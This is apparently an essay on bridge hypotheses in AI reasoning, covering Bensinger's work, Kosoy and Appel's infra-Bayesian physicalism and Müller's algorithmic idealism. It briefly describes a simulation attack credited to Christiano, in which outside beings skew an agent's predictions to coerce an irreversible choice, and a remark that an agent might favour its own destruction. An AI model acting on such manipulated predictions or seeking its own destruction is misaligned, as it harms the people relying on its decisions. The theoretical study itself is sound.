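| Physics | Adjacent grey and white tiles swap shades, but a white tile between a white one and a grey one turns black. A black tile between two white ones turns white, unless it touches a third white tile | Adjacent grey and white tiles swap shades |

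The next table follows the tiles through time, with w for white, b for black and g for grey. It gives the upper row and then the tiles to the left and right of Cai. The bottom row stays black throughout. (If a grey tile has several white neighbours, it turns white and they all turn grey.)

| Moment | Colours | Tiles on hypothesis A | Tiles on hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CYYM | w w w, w and g | w w w, w and g |
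| 2 | CYYY | w w g, w and w | w w g, w and w |
| 3 | CYCM | w b w, w and g | w g w, w and g |
| 4 | CYYY | w w g, w and w | g w g, w and w |
| 5 | Not yet known | w b w, w and g | w g w, g and g |

At the third moment, Cai receives cyan from the north. On hypothesis A the northern tile has turned black, while on B it is grey but looks the way black tiles do. The hypotheses predict the same colours so far, but for the fifth group A predicts CYCM and B predicts CMCM.

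B has simpler physics than A but a more complicated bridge, so Cai has to weigh the complexity of the physics against the complexity of the bridge. If Cai didn't penalize complicated bridges, it could conclude that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate rule connecting each of its atoms to some complex experience. This resembles Newman's problem, because an arbitrary list of pairs can connect anything with anything. If Cai insisted on the simplest possible bridge, on which things are exactly as it perceives them, it would conclude that the world consists of objects shaped like its own percepts, which is close to phenomenalism.

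Even if Cai used the same words for tiles and percepts, calling the tiles cyan, yellow and magenta, it would still need a bridge to compare the cyan it perceives with the cyan it only supposes to be there. A machine that examined its own hardware might find that each transistor has a positive or a negative voltage, but it would still need to know which voltage goes with a 1 in its data. The designers could hard-code the bridge, but they are not certain how percepts arise from physics, and the machine could not correct their mistakes or adapt if its hardware changed.

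A permanent division between percepts and the world seems compatible with physicalism, though it may sound like dualism. Bensinger (2014), in *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, answers that percepts and hypotheses have different functions, because the reasoner uses percepts to revise its hypotheses. Without a bridge, Cai would collect colours and never learn from them. The world may all be physical even though a reasoner describes some of it in two ways. This seems right, and fits the point that physicalism about the world does not require translation into physical terms.

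Bensinger mentions updateless decision theory as one possible way to do without bridges. A commenter on *Building Phenomenological Bridges* explains how it might work. The reasoner knows its own program and tries to prove what a possible world would be like if that program responded to certain inputs in certain ways. In doing so, it would discover which transistors in that world run the program, without a separate rule to identify them.

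### Damage and death

In *Bridge Collapse*, Bensinger argues that a reasoner with a fixed boundary between itself and the world cannot represent its own damage or death. He describes two machines, an agent called Alice and its environment, Everett. Whatever one prints appears on the other's input tape. Alice considers four hypotheses: Everett always prints 0, always prints 1, copies what Alice printed, or prints the opposite. If Alice prints 1 and receives 1, only "always 1" and "copies" remain, each with probability 0.5. A better agent would consider many more programs as hypotheses, but each would still be only a rule for what Everett prints.

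A real environment can also affect an agent without going through its percepts. A volcano can harm a robot physically, and a technician can alter its memory directly. An agent that expects its percepts to continue whatever happens might drop an anvil on itself to see what the result looks like. But if Cai had a hypothesis that linked its percepts to a sensor on its left side, it could work out that an anvil landing there would end them. It would then protect the sensor to achieve its other goals.

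Bensinger argues that even if a designer let the agent consider programs that halt, the agent would always judge programs without a halt instruction more likely, because they are shorter and the agent has never yet stopped receiving percepts.

A reader called V_V gave the simpler reply that the agent can represent its destruction as a state of the world in which it can never again get what it wants. Bensinger conceded this, but said that a reasoner needs to know about all the physical conditions of its thinking, not just when it will die.

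Another reader imagined an agent that finds a laptop, flips a bit in it, sees blue, and eventually concludes that it is the laptop. Bensinger replied that the ideal predictor is not computable and so does not appear among its own hypotheses, and that even a computable version can only represent programs that print digits. A later commenter pointed out that a program that predicts percepts well might simulate the physical world and read the percepts off one machine in it. The part that reads them off is a bridge that nobody had to design. If the simulated machine is destroyed, the program has no percepts left to read, and another program has to take over the prediction. The commenter added that an agent used to low rewards might favour its own destruction, because it would expect rewards nearer the average afterwards.

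So "cannot represent" is too strong for an agent whose hypotheses are programs. One such program could even describe the effects of a damaged memory, by supposing that the robot's body stops obeying the agent and behaves as a different agent would. But the agent's past percepts give it no reason to prefer this program to shorter ones in which it stays in control. Part of the difficulty affects every learner, since a learner that makes a fatal error cannot learn from it. A person knows to avoid falling anvils because she has seen what they do to other objects and believes she is made of the same kind of stuff. An agent with a fixed boundary has no natural way to express that belief.

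### A towel over the camera

In 2021, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed a formal theory of naturalized induction called *infra-Bayesian physicalism*. Kosoy explains their reasons in her interview with Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. She begins with Occam's razor. The laws of physics may be short, but they describe things such as quantum fields. A program that predicts a camera's pixels must also specify where in the universe the camera is and how the fields produce its readings. These bridge rules may be longer than the laws. A rule for reading percepts off a random clump of dust would be about as long, so before the agent has any data, it considers itself as likely to be the dust as to be a robot.

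Now suppose someone throws a towel over the camera, and all the pixels go black for the first time. One hypothesis is that the laws of physics change whenever this happens. "All the pixels are black" is easy to describe in terms of percepts, so the exception makes the program only slightly longer. If it takes ten more bits, the hypothesis has about a thousandth of the weight of ordinary physics, and the agent has observed nothing that counts against it. A physicist would give it far less weight, because she would have to single out one camera from everything else in the universe to write this exception into the laws.

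Kosoy also argues that percept-based agents cannot reason about their own origin. Part of the support for the theory of evolution is that it explains why people exist, and the theory also predicts that heavy use of antibiotics will lead to resistant bacteria. Kosoy says that statements about the time before an agent existed are meaningless to it if its hypotheses are about its own percepts. This is overstated, because one of the agent's programs could simulate billions of years of history before producing the first percept. But predicting that the agent would exist would not count in the program's favor, because the agent compares programs only by the percepts they predict.

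### Which programs the universe runs

A physicalist hypothesis is a joint belief about two things:

- **The physical state of the universe**, which belongs to a set Φ. Each hypothesis can use its own set, such as all possible histories of nine tiles or of some quantum fields.
- **The outputs of programs.** A member of the set Γ assigns an output to every program, including those that nobody has run.

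A reasoner needs beliefs about what programs will output because it cannot work out every output in advance. These beliefs are usually connected to its beliefs about the physical world. For example, if a computer is about to display the output of a program *P*, a reasoner that does not know what *P* will output does not know what the screen will show either.

Kosoy and Appel use such connections to define which programs the universe runs. Roughly, the universe runs a program *P* if the physical world would be different had *P*'s output been different. The *bridge transform* is the mathematical operation that applies this test to a hypothesis.

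As a simple example, suppose *P* can output 0 or 1, and the physical state is what a screen shows. With probability 0.6, a computer runs *P* and displays the output. Otherwise, it displays 0 without running *P*.

| | Screen shows 0 | Screen shows 1 |
|---|---|---|
| If *P* outputs 0 | 1 | 0 |
| If *P* outputs 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Whatever *P* outputs, the screen shows 0 with a probability of at least 0.4. Only the other 0.6 depends on *P*, so the transform gives a probability of at most 0.4 that the universe does *not* run *P*. In general, if *p*<sub>0</sub>(*x*) and *p*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) are the probabilities of physical state *x* when *P* outputs 0 and 1, this upper limit is 1 − *d*, where

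*d* = ½ Σ<sub>*x*</sub> |*p*<sub>0</sub>(*x*) − *p*<sub>1</sub>(*x*)|.

The agent uses the same test to find itself. It knows its own program, which takes the history of its percepts and actions and outputs the next action. Suppose that it wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. It considers what the world would be like if its program responded to a red room by raising the left hand, and what the world would be like if it raised the right. If there is a difference, the universe runs the program on that input, so it contains the agent seeing a red room. The agent can therefore test hypotheses against its percepts without a separate rule that says where it is. (By this test, neither of Cai's hypotheses contains Cai, because the tiles would change in the same way whatever Cai's program did.)

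The test depends only on whether the universe runs a program on a given input, so it does not count copies. Kosoy asks Filan to imagine a computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors. It is unclear whether that makes one agent or two, but the question does not arise in her theory.

The theory also needs hypotheses to be sets of probability distributions. The transform tests whether the physical world leaves *P*'s output open by setting the output to 0 in every case, then to 1 in every case, and checking whether the hypothesis still allows the result. Suppose the screen always shows 0 and nothing else depends on *P*. If the hypothesis is a single distribution that gives each output a probability of 0.5, it does not allow the output to be 0 in every case. *P* would then count as running even though it affects nothing, and so would practically every other program. A set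 that includes every probability from 0 to 1 for *P*'s output avoids this.

Kosoy and Appel's more general reason for using sets of probability distributions is that an agent cannot hold a complete description of a world that contains it. The agent may have good grounds for some probabilities and none for others. It judges each plan by the worst expected result across the distributions in the set.

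### The monotonicity problem

The transform can show with certainty that the universe runs a program, but never that it doesn't. In the example, even when the computer displays 0 without running *P*, something in the universe might depend on *P*. A more detailed description of the world could always reveal such a process.

Because the agent plans for the worst case, a preference that a program *not* run cannot affect its choices. Suppose a certain program amounts to a person in pain, and the agent counts it as a loss of 10 if the universe runs that program. In the worst case, the universe runs it somewhere whatever the agent does, so the loss is 10 on every plan. Only preferences *for* programs to run can affect what the agent chooses. Under this constraint, which Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle, running more programs can never increase the agent's loss.

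For example, if an agent cares only about being in a red room and being in a green room, it must rank having both experiences at least as high as having one, and having one at least as high as having neither. For a selfish agent, death is therefore the worst possible outcome. No agent of this kind can rank a world below the absence of any world, although people can easily imagine a world that bad.

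Kosoy and Appel suggest four responses, roughly in order of plausibility:

- Perfect physicalists must obey the principle, but human beings are not perfect physicalists and need a different theory.
- Something is wrong with the formalism. One could assume that the universe runs only the programs it must, but the agent's conclusions would then no longer fit together when it moved to a more detailed description.
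- Nobody can be certain that death is the end. Someone who prefers death to a terrible life may be giving some probability to an afterlife.
- We should accept the principle, strange as it is.

They also think it might do little harm in practice. An AI that served a human under this constraint would go wrong mainly if it had to choose between the destruction of everything and something even worse. About a year later, Kosoy still knew of no solution that did not require accepting something strange, but she considered the theory her best guess.

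The second response seems most likely to be right, because the principle depends on assumptions that most people reject. A doctor may suspect undetected suffering elsewhere in the universe and still have good reason to treat the patient in front of her. She does not plan only for the worst case, and she thinks the same pain in two places is worse than in one.

An agent built on this theory can care about things it never perceives, which is an advantage over agents whose goals concern only percepts. But its goals have to be about programs, which has an odd consequence for goals about objects. If it is supposed to make paperclips, it will want the universe to run programs that simulate a world full of paperclips, and a computer simulation will meet its goal as well as metal paperclips would. Kosoy accepts this in her conversation with Filan, but a designer who wanted a physical wall painted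 white probably would not.

### How much a bridge costs

Bridges may be less of a problem than Kosoy and Appel suggest. A program's length limits how much worse the percept-predicting agent can do than that program, so a bridge that adds 1,000 bits to the laws of physics adds at most 1,000 bits to the agent's total loss over its whole existence. That is very little for an agent whose camera may deliver millions of bits in a single image.

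Kosoy and Appel anticipated this objection and answer that learning may take agents with limited computing power much longer than the number of bits suggests. An agent that has to guess a password of *n* binary digits, and finds out only whether each guess is right, may need 2<sup>*n*</sup> guesses, which is over a billion for 30 digits. But almost every percept gives the agent some evidence about whether its bridge is correct, so learning a bridge is not much like guessing a password.

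Their better answer is that errors can be rare but important. A limit on the total loss does not determine when the agent incurs it. A total loss of 1,000 bits allows a hundred events to which the agent had given a probability of 1 in 1,024, and one of those events might be a disaster.

Kosoy believes that someone could even cause such an error deliberately, a problem she credits to Paul Christiano. Suppose that intelligent beings in another universe, with simple laws, want to influence ours. They simulate our agent's percepts and record them somewhere that is easy to describe. The hypothesis that the agent is in their simulation then needs only a short bridge. If this makes it 100 bits shorter than the true hypothesis, it gets 2<sup>100</sup> times the weight. The beings make the simulation match our world until the agent faces an irreversible choice, and then have it predict a catastrophe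 unless the agent does what they want. The prediction fails only after the agent has made the choice. Kosoy told Filan that the scenario seems absurd at first but becomes more convincing with thought. For a physicalist agent, neither hypothesis has to include a bridge, so the simulation hypothesis loses its overwhelming advantage, though it is still possible.

The scenario requires the agent to predict in some detail what these beings would want, so it is at best a speculative reason to avoid bridges. Kosoy and Appel had proved no limits on their own agent's losses when they proposed the theory, so they have not shown that it learns better. Kosoy also allows that some percept-based agents might discover physicalism. An agent needs a description of its own program to state a physicalist hypothesis. The ideal agent has no finite program, but an agent with access to a powerful enough computer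 might be able to use a short version of itself that runs on that computer.

### Starting from the observer

Another way to avoid bridges is to begin with experience and derive the world from it. The physicist Müller (2025) introduces this approach in *Algorithmic idealism* with a story about a patient dying in 2048. A company will scan the patient's brain and simulate it on a computer, and the patient asks, "Will I really wake up in the computer simulation?" The doctor, a physicalist, replies that there is a human being now and will be a simulation later, and that there is nothing more to know.

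Müller thinks the patient is asking a real question. But nobody else could check the answer, because the simulated person would claim to have woken up in either case. The standard Carnap applied to protocols in 1932 would exclude such a claim from science. Müller replies that physics should at least tell people what to expect, including in cases that only they can check.

He therefore asks what an observer in a given state should expect to experience next, rather than what the world is like. His two postulates concern the chances of what comes next. They allow several mathematical versions, all using algorithmic information theory, which also underlies the percept-predicting agent's preference for short programs. He derives from the postulates that the observer will seem to be part of an objective external world, though this description is approximate.

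For example, suppose a simple law of this kind gives each possible next percept the probability that the percept-predicting agent would calculate. Drawing percepts one by one with these probabilities gives the same results as choosing a single program at the start, with a probability equal to its weight, and following it forever. So the observer's percepts will follow some program, and any given short program is more likely to be chosen than any given long one. If the chosen program simulates a physical world and reads the percepts off part of it, the observer will seem to live in that world. But this shows only what experience would be like under such a law. It gives no independent reason to believe that experience follows one, and it does not determine which world the observer will seem to be in.

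This approach needs no bridge, because the external world is just part of a description of the observer's experience. But the description still has to be long enough to extract the percepts from the simulated world, so the towel problem returns. The percept-based agent believed that the laws change when everything goes black, with a thousandth of the weight it gave ordinary physics. Under the simple law above, such a change would be a real possibility the first time everything goes black, a thousandth as likely as ordinary physics.

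Müller nevertheless has an advantage over Mill's successors, who had to leave the whole order of experience unexplained. If his derivation succeeds, he has to leave only a law about what follows what unexplained, which is much less.

Müller also concludes from his theory that switching off a computer simulation does not generally end the experience of the people in it. An outsider could not test this by experiment, because she would see only the computer stop. Müller thus comes close to defending an expectation that Bensinger considers a defect in an agent, that of having more percepts after an anvil has crushed it. Kosoy's agent would expect no more percepts unless the universe ran its program somewhere else.
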